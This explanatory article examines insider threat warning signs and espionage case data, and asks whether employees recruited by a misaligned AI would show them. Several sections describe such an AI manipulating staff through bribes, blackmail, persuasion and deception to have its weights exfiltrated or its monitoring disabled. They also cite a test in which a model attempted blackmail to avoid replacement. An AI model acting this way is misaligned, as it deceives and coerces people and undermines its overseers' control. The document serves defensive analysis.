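# Warning signs of espionage and insiders persuaded by an AI

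## What are the classic warning signs, and what would recruitment by an AI involve?

An insider threat program is the set of people and procedures an organisation uses to try to notice, before harm is done, that someone it trusts may misuse that trust. An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's information, systems or premises, including contractors and suppliers. Insiders have sold secrets to foreign governments, leaked them, sabotaged computer systems and attacked colleagues. Investigators who reviewed such cases often found that problems such as heavy debts or a long quarrel with management had been visible beforehand. Programs therefore watch for indicators, which are observable facts or behaviours that they treat as signs of raised risk.

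These indicators come from experience with insiders who dealt with other people. AI safety researchers have since described how a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might win over an employee through conversation. Whether that employee would show the same signs depends on what the signs are and why anyone expects them.

### Where the indicators are written down

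US agencies publish their lists. An executive order of 2011 required insider threat programs to protect classified information, and a White House memorandum of 2012 required agencies to monitor what users do on classified networks, according to ODNI's *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which sets security policy across the government.)

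Officials use ODNI's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) to decide whether someone may hold a security clearance. The guidelines have thirteen headings, including allegiance, foreign influence, finances, alcohol, personal conduct and use of information technology. Each heading lists conditions that raise concern and conditions that ease it, and the official weighs them all together to judge the whole person. ODNI concedes that "there is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators."

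ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017) requires people with a clearance to report certain facts about themselves, such as foreign travel and close foreign ties, and certain conduct by cleared colleagues, such as alcohol abuse or an unwillingness to follow security rules. Training material describes the signs in more detail. CDSE's *Insider Threat Potential Risk Indicators*, a job aid from the Defense Department's security training centre, sorts them under nine headings. The U.S. Army's *Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting* (2025) lists them in tables, and for most of the items, a soldier who fails to report one can be punished.

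### Five families of signs

The headings differ from list to list, but most entries that matter for espionage fall into five families.

Stressors are events that put a person under strain, such as a divorce, a death in the family, debt or a missed promotion. CDSE counts demotion, suspension, bankruptcy and foreclosure as stressors too. Debt worries clearance officials because someone short of money may turn to crime to get it. They may excuse debts that followed a divorce, a lost job or a medical emergency if the person handled the debts responsibly, so a stressor does not in itself count against a person.

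A person with a grievance blames someone for the strain. CDSE lists expressions of ill will towards the government or the employer, along with complaints to human resources and declining performance ratings, which may also indicate a grievance. The clearance guidelines also cover sympathy with people who use unlawful means to retaliate against the government for perceived wrongs.

Foreign ties take up a large part of every list. They include relatives abroad, foreign property and passports, frequent travel, and any dealings with a foreign intelligence service. ODNI's rules require clearance holders to report a friendship with a foreign national if it involves affection, obligation, or an exchange of personal information, whether they meet in person or only online. But the rules define a foreign national as a person who is not a US citizen or national, which excludes chatbots. A separate,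 broader rule requires clearance holders to report any attempt to draw classified information out of them, "regardless of means."

Lifestyle warning signs mostly involve money, drink, drugs and travel. The U.S. Army asks its people to look for purchases that a salary cannot explain, large debts suddenly repaid, wealth explained by an inheritance or gambling luck, and short foreign trips that make little sense as holidays. People with a Top Secret clearance must report their own unusual gains of $10,000 or more.

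The fifth family of warning signs is workplace conduct. It covers entering buildings or systems at odd hours, seeking information without a "need to know", volunteering for assignments that widen one's access, copying files without permission, and browsing internal servers well beyond one's job. A person has a need to know only if their duties require the material, so a clearance alone is not enough.

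The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *What are potential risk indicators (PRI)?*, separates indicators of increased vulnerability from those that may signal an imminent and serious threat. Stressors and grievances are mainly signs of vulnerability, because they are reasons to think a person could be won over. Unauthorised copying is closer to the act itself, since anyone who wants to pass on files has to get hold of them, whatever the motive. An AI that could recruit people without any prior vulnerability would therefore weaken signs of vulnerability far more than signs like unauthorised copying.

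### How programs gather them

Much of the information comes from people reporting on themselves and each other, but some warning signs go unreported. ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing on the reporting rules, notes that after several espionage cases, co-workers recalled unusual behaviour that they had not known how or to whom to report.

Automated checks supply much of the rest. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* describes how the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) checks criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records for as long as a person remains eligible for a clearance. Its staff follow up the alerts they judge valid. In February 2026, the agency extended an FBI service that reports changes to a person's criminal record in real time to a wider group of contractors (DCSA, 2026). The trade outlet ExecutiveGov reported in May 2026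 that the agency had dropped periodic reinvestigations for contractors under continuous vetting, who instead update a questionnaire every five years. Agencies also monitor activity on their classified networks. According to DISA's *Insider Threat Job Aid* for managers, a senior official in each agency must bring all this together across the counterintelligence, security, law enforcement, legal, information assurance and human resources offices.

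### The critical pathway

A list of signs does not explain how a trusted employee becomes a dangerous one. The usual account is the critical pathway, which Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), drew from case reports and earlier studies. It has four elements that lead up to a hostile act, and they tend to arrive in roughly this order:

1. Personal predispositions: a medical or psychiatric condition that affects judgement, a difficult personality, earlier rule-breaking, or ties to people with adverse interests.
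2. Stressors, which may be personal, professional or financial, and which press on those predispositions.
3. Concerning behaviours that other people can see, such as quarrels, security violations or unreported travel.
4. Problematic organisational responses. Managers may ignore the behaviour, or they may react so harshly that they make matters worse.

An invented case shows how the elements connect. Paul is a network engineer at a firm that builds radar. He once lost a job for reading colleagues' email, and he takes criticism badly. His wife leaves him, and a few months later the firm promotes a younger colleague over him. He begins to skip meetings, argues with the new team leader and plugs an unapproved storage drive into his work computer. His manager dislikes confrontation and ignores this behavior until someone finds the drive. The firm then suspends Paul for a week without asking him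 any questions, and guards march him out of the building. He comes back furious and offers drawings to a foreign competitor.

Paul could have left this path at several points. Shaw and Sellers stress that mitigating factors or a good intervention can turn people away from it even when every element is present, and that only a very small share of any workforce shows all the elements. They also expect the hostile act to need preparation, such as research, rehearsal, attempts at access and deception, and others may notice some of this.

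The critical pathway model rests on the strong premise that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts," as Shaw and Sellers write. Without the old dismissal, the divorce, the lost promotion and the temper, the model would give no reason to examine Paul more closely. If conversation with an AI could move a contented employee to act, that person would reach the end of the pathway without passing through its first two stages.

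### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

How useful an indicator is depends on its hit rate, the share of recruited insiders who show it, and its false-alarm rate, the share of loyal employees who show it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency employs 10,000 people, that five of them are recruited insiders, and that debt trouble has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Four insiders and about 500 loyal employees are then in debt trouble, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people with the sign is an insider. The sign is still informative, because an insider is sixteen times as likely to show it as a loyal employee (80 divided by 5). If insiders recruited in some new way had debt trouble only as often as loyal employees, the hit rate for them would drop to 5 per cent and the ratio to one. Debt trouble would then not help to identify them, and the agency would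 still have about 500 false alarms.

The classic signs can therefore fail to detect a new kind of insider even if the programs and the loyal workforce stay the same. CDSE cautions that not every insider shows every sign and that some people who show one are doing nothing wrong. Estimates of how often known spies showed these signs have to come from the case studies, which cover only the spies whom investigators caught.

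### What recruitment by an AI would involve

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) examines this scenario at a company that uses its own most advanced model in-house. The model may have picked up goals in training that its makers did not intend. Whatever those goals are, it could pursue them better without restrictions, so it has a reason to escape, for instance by having its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) copied to an outside server. Employees hold the permissions and make the decisions. In the paper, a manipulation attack is an attempt by the AI to influence those decisions in a way that benefits the AI and harms the employee or the company.

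The paper divides manipulation into three types, which an AI could combine:

- Incentivisation changes what the employee stands to gain or lose. The AI might promise an ambitious engineer a great reward. It might also threaten to reveal something compromising, which the employee confided to it or which it pieced together from public sources.
- Persuasion changes the employee's beliefs or values, so that they act of their own accord. The argument may offer reasons that are valid, at least on the surface, or it may exploit social, emotional or cognitive biases.
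- Deception plants a false belief that leads to the desired act, either through a false statement or through leaving out contrary evidence.

Bribery and blackmail by an AI would resemble the cases that the indicators came from. Debt could make a bribe attractive, a guilty secret could make a threat work, and any money paid might be noticed. Persuasion, at least in principle, requires no debt, secret or payment. Dassanayake and colleagues describe employees who take up an AI's cause in good faith because it has convinced them that it is a moral patient (a being whose welfare matters for its own sake) and that its welfare calls for freedoms the safety rules deny it. They take no position on whether such a claim could be true, but they worry that an AI could use it disingenuously on people who sincerely want to do right.

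The process could also be slow and spread over many people. In another of the paper's scenarios, an AI assigned to safety research gains credibility through useful work, then says each request for wider access will speed up the next breakthrough. It tailors its arguments to each researcher's motives and builds an informal network of supporters who think they are advancing safety. Much of this would look like helpful behavior to an outside observer.

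The paper covers only AI companies, and most of their employees are probably not subject to the clearance rules described above. But the scenario is no longer limited to those companies. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models now run on the US military's classified networks and that the military's GenAI.mil platform has passed 1.3 million users. Employees with sensitive access can also talk to consumer chatbots at home, where their employer can't monitor the conversations.

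No real case of a misaligned AI recruiting an insider is publicly known. The nearest evidence comes from tests. Dassanayake and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude 4 Opus attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement. They judged in mid-2025 that models had not yet shown they could carry out sophisticated manipulation attacks in real settings, although in experiments models were already at least as persuasive as people on some tasks. Without cases, nobody can measure a hit rate for insiders persuaded by an AI, so any estimate has to come from people in comparable situations.

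Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that agencies should treat the AI model itself as an insider, since it has authorised access and could leak, sabotage or steal. They recommend adversarial testing, continuous monitoring and control measures for the model. That is a separate problem from an AI recruiting a person. The classic indicators, such as marital or financial trouble, apply to the person a model might persuade but hardly apply to the model itself.

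### Accomplice, advocate, helper

A persuaded insider is an insider who acts for an AI because the AI changed their beliefs, loyalties or view of what is right. Insiders who fit this definition can act in very different ways. Suppose an AI wants its monitoring on one research server switched off, and an administrator has the authority to do it.

An administrator who believes the AI deserves to be free, and who secretly makes a change at night knowing the company would forbid it, is a covert accomplice. Such a person may have had no stressor or grievance, but hiding a commitment or acting on it can leave signs, called behavioural residue, whatever led to the commitment.

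A second administrator holds the same belief and argues for it openly. She writes a memo, raises it in meetings and asks permission to switch the monitoring off. Her colleagues know what she thinks, so there is no concealment to detect, and disagreeing with a security policy breaks no rule. Programs have reason to be careful with people like her. The U.S. Army, for example, tells its personnel not to report activity that the First Amendment protects unless specific facts suggest something illicit behind it.

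A third administrator switches off the monitoring because the AI has falsely told him that the monitoring is corrupting an experiment. He is an unwitting helper rather than a persuaded insider, because his loyalties have not changed. Official definitions of insider threat still cover him because they include unwitting harm. He has nothing to hide, so he may mention the change to his manager. He is about as likely as any loyal employee to be in debt or going through a divorce, and either would be a coincidence.

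## How often did known spies show the warning signs?

The fullest public figures come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Pentagon created in 1986 after learning that John Walker, a Navy radioman, had been spying for about 20 years. Its researchers code public information about American spies, case by case, into databases. Their counts are the closest thing available to hit rates for the classic warning signs, and they give a baseline for judging which signs an insider persuaded by an AI might show.

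Known spies showed the warning signs less often than one might expect from the official lists. Personal crises appear in a minority of the case records, and the most common signs were often part of the theft itself.

### Two sets of cases

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences. Most were convicted, and the rest include people who defected, died or received immunity before a trial. The data come mainly from newspapers, magazines, biographies and published case histories. Herbig groups the spies by when they began: 68 before 1980, 74 during the 1980s and 67 from 1990 onwards.

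Some of the spies were not insiders. In the latest group, 44 per cent held no current security clearance, and Marc Knapp was an unemployed collector of military hardware who offered a fighter jet to an undercover agent he believed was buying for Iran.

Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) focused more on the workplace in *The Resource Exfiltration Project*, a study of 83 people who had removed Defense Department material without authorisation. All had been arrested after November 1985 and had pleaded guilty or been convicted by the end of 2017, and all but one were current or former service members, civilian employees or contractors of the department. Two researchers coded each case separately on 392 variables, and a third settled the disagreements they could not resolve. They too used only public sources. The two studies share some cases, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than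 agreement between independent samples would be.

Of the 66 people in Herbig's latest group whose route into espionage is known, 39 volunteered, which is about 60 per cent. Foreign intelligence services recruited 16, or about a quarter, while friends recruited eight and relatives three. Only part of the group therefore fits the popular picture of espionage, in which a foreign officer picks out a troubled employee and pays for secrets.

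Payment was also less common than people tend to assume. Of the 50 people in the latest group whose pay is known, 34 (68 per cent) received nothing, though many of them had probably hoped for money. Across all three groups, about half of the unpaid spies were intercepted before they could hand anything over, and another quarter acted from ideology or loyalty to another country and did not ask to be paid.

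Money played some part for 37 of the 67 people in Herbig's latest group (55 per cent), and divided loyalties for 30 (45 per cent). Herbig's summary gives lower figures, 28 and 22 per cent, because they are shares of the 134 motives that coders recorded for the group. When coders chose each person's only or main motive, they chose money for 25 people and divided loyalties for 24.

Herbig uses "divided loyalties" to mean a commitment to another country or cause that the person puts before the United States. Of the 30 spies with divided loyalties, 13 were born in the United States, so the motive was not confined to immigrants. Conviction has thus been a common reason for recent spying, although these figures do not show how the spies came to hold their convictions.

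### Crises, debts and sudden wealth

An appendix to Herbig's study examines whether each person had a personal crisis in the six months before they began spying. It uses a two-stage account in which a problem builds over some months, then a smaller event, the trigger, prompts the person to act. For instance, someone may be coping with a divorce until another lawyer's bill arrives.

The coders seldom found a trigger on record. They noted an immediate financial crisis in 16 cases, a conflict at work or with another person in 16, a separation or divorce in five and a threat to the person or their family in two. At most 39 of the 209 people, or 19 per cent, had any of these triggers on record.

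The longer-running problems were more common. The most common was trouble with debt, which sources reported for 68 people (33 per cent). They described 36 people (17 per cent) as greedy or eager for money. They also reported marital problems for 20 people, extramarital affairs for 20 (the two groups may overlap), and the death of a relative or close friend for seven.

Herbig acknowledges that a great deal of the information behind these numbers is missing but does not say how much. Each percentage is a share of all 209 people, so a spy whose finances no reporter looked into counts the same as one who was solvent. If the reports of debt are accurate, at least a third of this group were in debt.

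Jaros and colleagues found fewer signs of money trouble. They checked each case against 75 specific conditions drawn from an earlier version of the government's clearance guidelines, and only 21 of the 83 people matched any of the financial ones. Nine were unable or unwilling to pay their debts, and eight had wealth that their known income could not explain. Yet money was the most common motive, found in 40 of the 79 people whose motives are known. The researchers concluded that these people were usually driven by greed rather than debt. That may be right, but the conclusion depends on public sources mentioning debts, and a press report of an arrest may well leave out an unpaid loan.

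Trouble at work, such as a demotion, a revoked clearance or a refusal of leave, contributed to the decision to spy for 20 of the 83 people (24 per cent). A divorce, an affair or a similar event contributed for eight, and a personal loss such as a bereavement or bankruptcy for four. These total at most 32 people, so at least 51 had no such event on record.

The table sets the two studies side by side. They define some of the signs differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

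| Sign | Herbig, 209 people | Jaros and colleagues, 83 people |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble with debt | 68 (33%) | 9 (11%), unable or unwilling to pay |
| Unexplained wealth | 44 (21%) | 8 (10%) |
| Separation, divorce or similar | 19 (9%) | 8 (10%), where it contributed to the decision |
| Conflict or setback at work | 16 (8%), as a trigger; includes conflicts outside work | 20 (24%), where it contributed to the decision |
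| Marked change in behaviour | 29 (14%), before or during the espionage | 32 (39%), includes other concerning behaviour that someone noticed |

Unlike the other signs in the table, unexplained wealth usually appears after the espionage. It depends on someone paying the spy, and most of the spies in Herbig's latest group were not paid.

### The signs with the highest rates

All 83 people in the Resource Exfiltration Project matched at least one condition under the guideline on handling protected information, and 82 matched at least one under the guideline on personal conduct. Eighty-one had broken the rules for protecting information, and 65 had kept protected material at home or in another unauthorised place.

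These rates are close to circular because the researchers had selected people for taking protected material. Jaros and colleagues acknowledge that a person who matches such a condition has probably already committed a serious crime, and that by then it is likely too late to step in.

Looking for material outside one's own job is a more useful sign, since it can come before the theft. Yet only 27 of the 83 (33 per cent) had made an improper effort to obtain or view information they had no need to know. Many of the others may have taken material they could already access through their work. An insider persuaded by an AI to take such material would likewise have no reason to look elsewhere.

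Foreign ties were also common. Not counting handlers, 44 of the 83 had a foreign relative, friend or associate who could have exposed them to pressure or persuasion. In Herbig's latest group, 39 of 67 had business or professional connections abroad and 31 had foreign relatives. This is partly because the offences include acting as an agent of a foreign government and exporting restricted technology.

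Part of it also reflects that 23 people in that group were naturalised citizens. Of these, 22 had foreign relatives, but so do most naturalised citizens who never break a security rule.

In 32 of the 83 cases, someone saw worrying behaviour or a change in behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those someone reported it. Twenty-one of the spies (25 per cent) told at least one person who was neither an accomplice nor a handler about what they were doing. Ten confided in friends and nine in colleagues, and smaller numbers told relatives or people they knew online.

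Witnesses seem more likely to report some kinds of signs than others. Herbig describes focus groups run for PERSEREC in 2005, whose members said they would report a colleague for keeping classified papers at home because they could see how it related to security. They saw less clearly how heavy drinking, absence from work or a failing marriage did. If people act as they said they would, programs receive more reports of conduct close to espionage than of the troubles that are supposed to lead up to it.

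### Caught spies, remembered lives

These studies cover only people who came to the authorities' attention, which can make the classic signs look more common among spies than they are. Suppose 20 people are spying, and ten of them have visible troubles such as debt or heavy drinking. Investigators catch six of those ten, because their troubles attract attention, but only two of the other ten. A researcher who studied the eight caught spies would find that 75 per cent had visible troubles, when the true figure for all 20 is 50 per cent.

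Nobody knows how large this effect is in the real data, because measuring it would require information about spies who have not been found. The effect could also be reversed for some signs. An employee who offers secrets to an undercover agent gets caught whether or not they are in debt.

Hindsight is a separate problem. After an arrest, colleagues and reporters go back over the spy's life, and a divorce or an outburst that meant little at the time seems to explain the spying. Herbig notes that spies, once caught, also tend to view their past intentions generously, and that for some of them these later justifications are the only evidence of motive.

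Jaros and colleagues counted a life event only if it had "facilitated" the decision to take material, so someone had to judge its influence from public accounts written after the fact. Hindsight therefore raises some of the counts while missing information lowers them, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

Interviews can fill some of the gaps. *Developing a conceptual model for insider threat* draws on 99 insider attacks in Britain, and its researchers spoke to investigators, managers and co-workers who had known the insider. They found several routes to an attack, and describe types such as "the show off", "the career criminal" and "the addict" as well as the familiar disgruntled employee. These accounts are more detailed than press reports, but the people interviewed already knew about the attack when they gave them.

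Neither PERSEREC study coded a matching group of loyal employees, which is the most serious gap for anyone who wants to use the signs. Without that group, we can't tell how often loyal employees show the same signs, and the hit rates alone can mislead.

For example, 79 of the 83 people in the Resource Exfiltration Project (95 per cent) were men, and being male was the only demographic pattern the researchers found. But Herbig reports that men hold about four times as many government and military jobs with access to secrets as women do. If roughly 80 per cent of loyal employees in such jobs are men, an insider is only about 1.2 times as likely to be male as a loyal colleague (95 divided by 80).

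Neither study allows the same comparison for debt, divorce or trouble at work.

Spies moved by belief are the closest human match to an insider won over by argument, and Ana Montes is the best-known American example. An analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), she spied for Cuba for 16 years, until her arrest in September 2001. At her sentencing she said that she had "felt morally obligated to help the island defend itself." Latell (2014), in *New revelations about Cuban spy Ana Montes*, describes her as openly enamoured of Fidel Castro, so she visibly showed one of the signs on the official lists, sympathy with a foreign power, but this did not stop her career. According to The Washington Times (2003), she first came under suspicion in 1994, but investigators could not prove anything, and she went on passing secrets until they discovered her in late 1999. She is one of only 11 people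 in the Resource Exfiltration Project who spied for more than ten years. Another believer, Walter Kendall Myers, spied for Cuba with his wife Gwendolyn for three decades and took no money. These famous cases may not be typical. Herbig's figures on personal crises do not separate believers from people who sold secrets, so they cannot show whether believers as a group had fewer debts or divorces.

### Does the critical pathway predict anything?

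The critical pathway is based on cases like these and shares their weaknesses. PERSEREC examined the pathway's first stage, personal predispositions, when the Defense Department was considering psychological screening for most or all applicants. Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, reviewed the unclassified research and interviewed nine specialists. The preface to their report calls the pathway "a descriptive framework rather than a predictive model". It can help organise what is known about someone who has already attacked, but nobody had shown that it could identify that person in advance.

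Baweja and colleagues do not dismiss predispositions. They consider it well established that traits such as narcissism, a tendency to anger and poor social skills are relevant to the risk. Their doubts concern how much use the traits are in practice:

- Few studies contain any psychological data on insiders, and those that do often rely on assessments made after the event.
- The links are likely to be small on average, although similar in size to some well-accepted ones, such as the link between intelligence and occupational success.
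- Some of the traits, including introversion and narcissism, are so common that screening for them would flag a great many harmless people.
- The case studies reveal no single profile of an insider who attacks.

They advised against screening everyone and suggested starting with the most sensitive jobs. They also warned that a test at hiring is not enough, because a person's risk changes over a career.

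CREST's *Implications of the critical pathway to insider risk for current personnel security* describes software that has since turned the pathway into a scoring tool. An analyst answers a series of questions about an employee, and the software produces an overall score and compares it with the scores of known offenders. A new case takes about two hours. Different analysts tend to reach similar scores, so they apply the questions consistently, but this does not show that a high score predicts an attack.

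The model adds up the risk factors, mostly with equal weights. Its developers say they do not know whether risk accumulates this way or jumps once a person passes some threshold, or how long the effect of a stressor lasts. They have not yet shown that scores predict later attacks, which would require following people over time.

A pilot study included a comparison group, which most of this field lacks. Average scores were 14.8 for employees with a clean record, 27.0 for people referred for investigation, and 51.7 for known offenders from the archives. The order is encouraging, but the result is preliminary. Known offenders might also score higher partly because investigations turn up facts that an ordinary personnel file would not contain.

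A persuaded insider may have no obvious troubles, so it matters whether the pathway would detect such a person. Its developers accept that it looks for unusual people and could miss those who move quietly towards an attack. They cite Montes as an example of someone who stays composed and goes unnoticed.

However, they also claim that, in their experience, people who acted from greed or ideology had nearly always become disgruntled at work as well, especially when one looked past the more obvious facts. If so, an AI might find it hard to persuade a contented employee by argument alone, and signs of grievance would still have some use as warnings.

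The published figures neither confirm this nor rule it out. Herbig's coders recorded disgruntlement as a motive, main or minor, for 20 of the 67 people in the latest group. Others may have been unhappy at work without that being a motive. But the harder investigators look for resentment in a known spy's life, the more likely they are to find it, and they would find a grievance in nearly any long career they examined this closely. A fair test would require examining loyal colleagues just as closely.

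### Signs as a reason to help

People who run insider threat programs can reasonably argue that a sign is worth noticing even if it does not identify a spy, because the person showing it may need help. Jaros and colleagues call the signs "intervention points", moments when the department could turn a person back from harm and keep them as a productive employee.

Their data give some support to the idea that such moments exist. For 74 of the 83 people, there was no evidence that they had taken the job to steal from it. Most had apparently started as ordinary employees and changed later. The researchers recommend training the people who issue disciplinary notices, so that a demotion does not lead to a grudge, and finding better ways to bring people back after a suspension.

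On this view, false alarms matter less, because offering debt counselling to the wrong person does much less harm than investigating them. If an agency offers counselling to 500 employees and only four would ever have sold secrets, the other 496 have still had some useful advice.

How well this works depends on whether employees see it as help. Baweja and colleagues warn that screening for mental health problems can add to the stigma around them and lead people to avoid treatment. Something similar could happen with debt or drinking if employees who were offered support also got a note in their security file. It is also unclear how many attacks such support prevents, since an employee who was talked out of espionage looks the same in the records as one who never considered it.

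The argument is strongest for insiders with problems a manager can respond to, such as a divorce, a debt or an unfair demotion. An employee who is happy at work but has become convinced that an AI deserves to be free has no such problem, and counselling or a fairer appraisal would not address the belief.

### What exposed Nathan Laatsch

The warning signs in a case can differ from the evidence that leads to an arrest, as a recent case shows. Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist with a Top Secret clearance, joined the DIA in 2019 and worked with its Insider Threat Division. On 26 August 2026 he pleaded guilty to passing national defence information to a foreign government, though the recipient was an undercover FBI agent. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, called him a "watcher" who broke trust, and cited a report that he had meant to help Germany.

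Laatsch showed some of the classic signs. He had become disillusioned with the US administration, a political grievance that many loyal employees may have shared. According to SC Media's *DIA IT specialist charged in espionage attempt*, he transcribed sensitive material at his desk and hoped for citizenship abroad in return. Unauthorised copying and a wish for foreign citizenship both fit the official lists.

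The FBI started its operation in March 2025 after a tip that someone had offered classified information, according to the Justice Department announcement reproduced in Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information* (2025). The offer came in an email from Laatsch, who criticised the administration and offered secrets to a "friendly foreign government", according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. He copied material over the following weeks, while dealing with a supposed foreign official who worked for the FBI. Agents arrested him in May, after he had left material at an agreed spot.

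His case resembles many others in this respect. For the latest group in Herbig's study, public sources mention 107 methods of detection, of which 62 were surveillance or tips and 27 were telephone taps, confessions or offers to sell. Financial analysis appears only among the remaining 18, and was used only on people already under suspicion. These figures are rough because the authorities often conceal how they caught someone.

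Laatsch's grievance may explain why he acted, but his offer exposed him. Anyone who offers to help a foreign government has to approach a stranger first, and someone may report the approach. An insider persuaded by an AI would already be talking to it and so wouldn't need to make that approach.

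## Which warning signs depend on having a human recruiter?

Laatsch had to write to a stranger because spying for a foreign government takes at least two people. Secret meetings, gifts and short trips abroad appear on official lists of warning signs because a spy and a recruiter have to find, judge and reward each other. Debt and unauthorised copying have other causes. A sign should remain useful for spotting insiders persuaded by an AI only if its cause is still present, so it helps to sort the signs by cause.

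### Four causes

Some warning signs predate recruitment, such as a divorce, a debt, a grudge or a relative abroad. Others come from the relationship with a recruiter, such as unreported contacts, embassy visits and unexplained money. The harmful act can also produce signs, such as copied files or attempts to reach material outside the person's job. The person may also lie or tamper with records to hide any of this.

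The sorting is rough because some signs can have more than one cause. An employee who often stays late may want to copy files while the office is empty, or may be avoiding an unhappy home.

*Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting (CIAR)* (2011), a Department of Defense directive on what staff must report, lists 24 signs of foreign intelligence activity. By a rough count, 12 concern the act of spying, such as removing classified material or storing it at home. Nine concern a recruiter, including contact with a foreign intelligence service, attempts to put staff under an obligation through favours or gifts, odd foreign trips and unexplained wealth. Two concern concealment, such as asking a colleague to certify that documents were destroyed when the colleague did not see it happen. The remaining one is the discovery of a hidden listening device.

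The directive's 24 signs do not include divorce, bereavement or grievances, and they include debt only when someone suddenly pays it off. Vulnerabilities such as these come from the clearance guidelines and training material. The Department of Defense (2020) has since updated the directive, but the Army's 2025 list repeats many of the original 24.

So about half of the directive's signs do not depend on a recruiter at all, while more than a third do.

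### The recruitment cycle and its traces

*An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, Burkett's 2013 article in the CIA's journal, describes the cycle CIA officers follow to recruit foreigners. They spot a possible source, assess them, develop a relationship, recruit them, handle them, and eventually pass them to another officer or end contact. Foreign services that target Americans do much the same.

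Imagine that Nadia designs antennas for a defence contractor, and that Viktor, a foreign intelligence officer, poses as a trade consultant.

**Spotting.** Viktor looks for people with access to what his service wants. He hears Nadia speak at a conference and emails to ask for her slides. Texas A&M's *Foreign collection methods* lists conferences, foreign visits, job enquiries and requests for information among the methods that account for over 80 per cent of targeting cases. The email leaves a record, but it seems innocent to Nadia.

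**Assessing.** The recruiter now wants to know what Nadia has access to and what might persuade her. *Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage* (Cunliffe, 2023) describes how Cold War services bugged homes and embassies to learn about unhappy marriages, money problems and political doubts. Officers can now learn some of this from social media or stolen databases. This stage may leave no trace in Nadia's behaviour, because she need not know about it.

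**Developing.** Viktor does Nadia a small favour, which gives them a reason to meet again. He takes her to lunch, brings presents and praises her work. Burkett writes that the officer should progress from associate to friend to confidant, and ideally become the only person who seems to understand the source. This stage leaves the most evidence: repeated meetings, gifts, and a foreign friendship that Nadia has a duty to report. At some point the contact also becomes secret. In The Daily Beast's *This Is How the Russians Recruit You*, a man who dealt with a Russian officer recalls that this happened when he suggested meeting away from his workplace.

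**Recruiting.** Viktor asks Nadia for something she should not give him. Officers often start with a small request, such as Burkett's example of an internal telephone directory. Viktor takes a risk by asking, because she may refuse and report him. Cunliffe cites a former KGB officer who said that pitches made without an earlier friendship put great pressure on the target and often failed.

**Handling.** Viktor is now her handler, the person who directs a recruited source and keeps up the relationship. He tells her what to collect, arranges how to receive it, pays her and reassures her. Travel, covert messages and money can leave traces. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, earned less than $70,000 a year but paid more than $500,000 in cash for a house and drove a $40,000 Jaguar to work.

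**Handover.** When Viktor's posting ends, a stranger takes his place. Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* notes that this can be hard on a source who has trusted one person with a life-changing secret, so Nadia's mood may change for no reason her colleagues can see.

Human recruitment does not always leave this many signs. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Wilder, 2017) describes how Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow for a total of nine years, wrote to his handlers anonymously and insisted that they never learn who he was. Online contact leaves even fewer signs. Cunliffe reports that Germany's domestic intelligence service accused China in 2017 of targeting more than 10,000 Germans through networks such as LinkedIn, and that the service had little means of telling these approaches from ordinary networking. Signs of a relationship with a recruiter were therefore weakening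 before AI could hold a conversation.

Officers still value in-person meetings because they need to judge whether a source is honest or working for the other side. A misaligned AI might face a similar problem. Developers test their models in staged situations, so the AI could not rule out that a sympathetic employee was part of a test.

### Why people agree to spy

The traditional explanation for why people spy is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise and ego. Compromise means that the recruiter has a hold over the person, usually a damaging secret. Petkus notes that some versions add coercion and excitement.

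Each motive has a familiar warning sign. Debt suggests that someone might be recruited with money, and sympathy for a foreign cause suggests ideology. An affair or a crime leaves someone open to blackmail. Feeling undervalued suggests ego, and Burkett includes in this category the officer passed over for promotion and the disgruntled diplomat, who mainly want revenge.

ASIS's *All About MICE*, which applies the scheme to private companies, says that most recruits have more than one motive. Petkus gives the example of people who accept payment but act mainly out of anger at a system that has hurt their pride.

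Burkett thinks MICE is no longer useful, because it trains officers to look for weaknesses and doesn't explain well why people keep spying. His example is Ames, who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985, planning a single sale of information for $50,000 to avoid bankruptcy. The KGB officer Victor Cherkashin paid him and made no threats. He told Ames that the KGB's only concern was his safety, and asked which CIA sources might be able to expose him. Ames wrote down the names of almost all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union. His debt explains why he went to the embassy, but not why he gave away so much more than he had planned to sell.

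Burkett's alternative borrows six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who studied how salespeople and fundraisers get people to agree:

- Reciprocation: people feel they should return a favour.
- Authority: they defer to someone who seems powerful or knowledgeable.
- Scarcity: they want an opportunity more when it is about to disappear.
- Commitment and consistency: having said or done something small, they try to act in line with it. During the Korean War, Chinese interrogators got American prisoners to write that life at home was imperfect, then to expand on and defend what they had written. Some ended up confessing to war crimes that had never happened.
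- Liking: they agree more readily with people who resemble them and praise them.
- Social proof: they look to what others do to decide what is right.

None of the six principles requires a debt, a failing marriage or a grudge. Burkett presents this as an advantage, since officers could recruit people they would overlook if they relied on MICE. If he is right, these signs of vulnerability are less reliable than they look, even when the recruiter is human.

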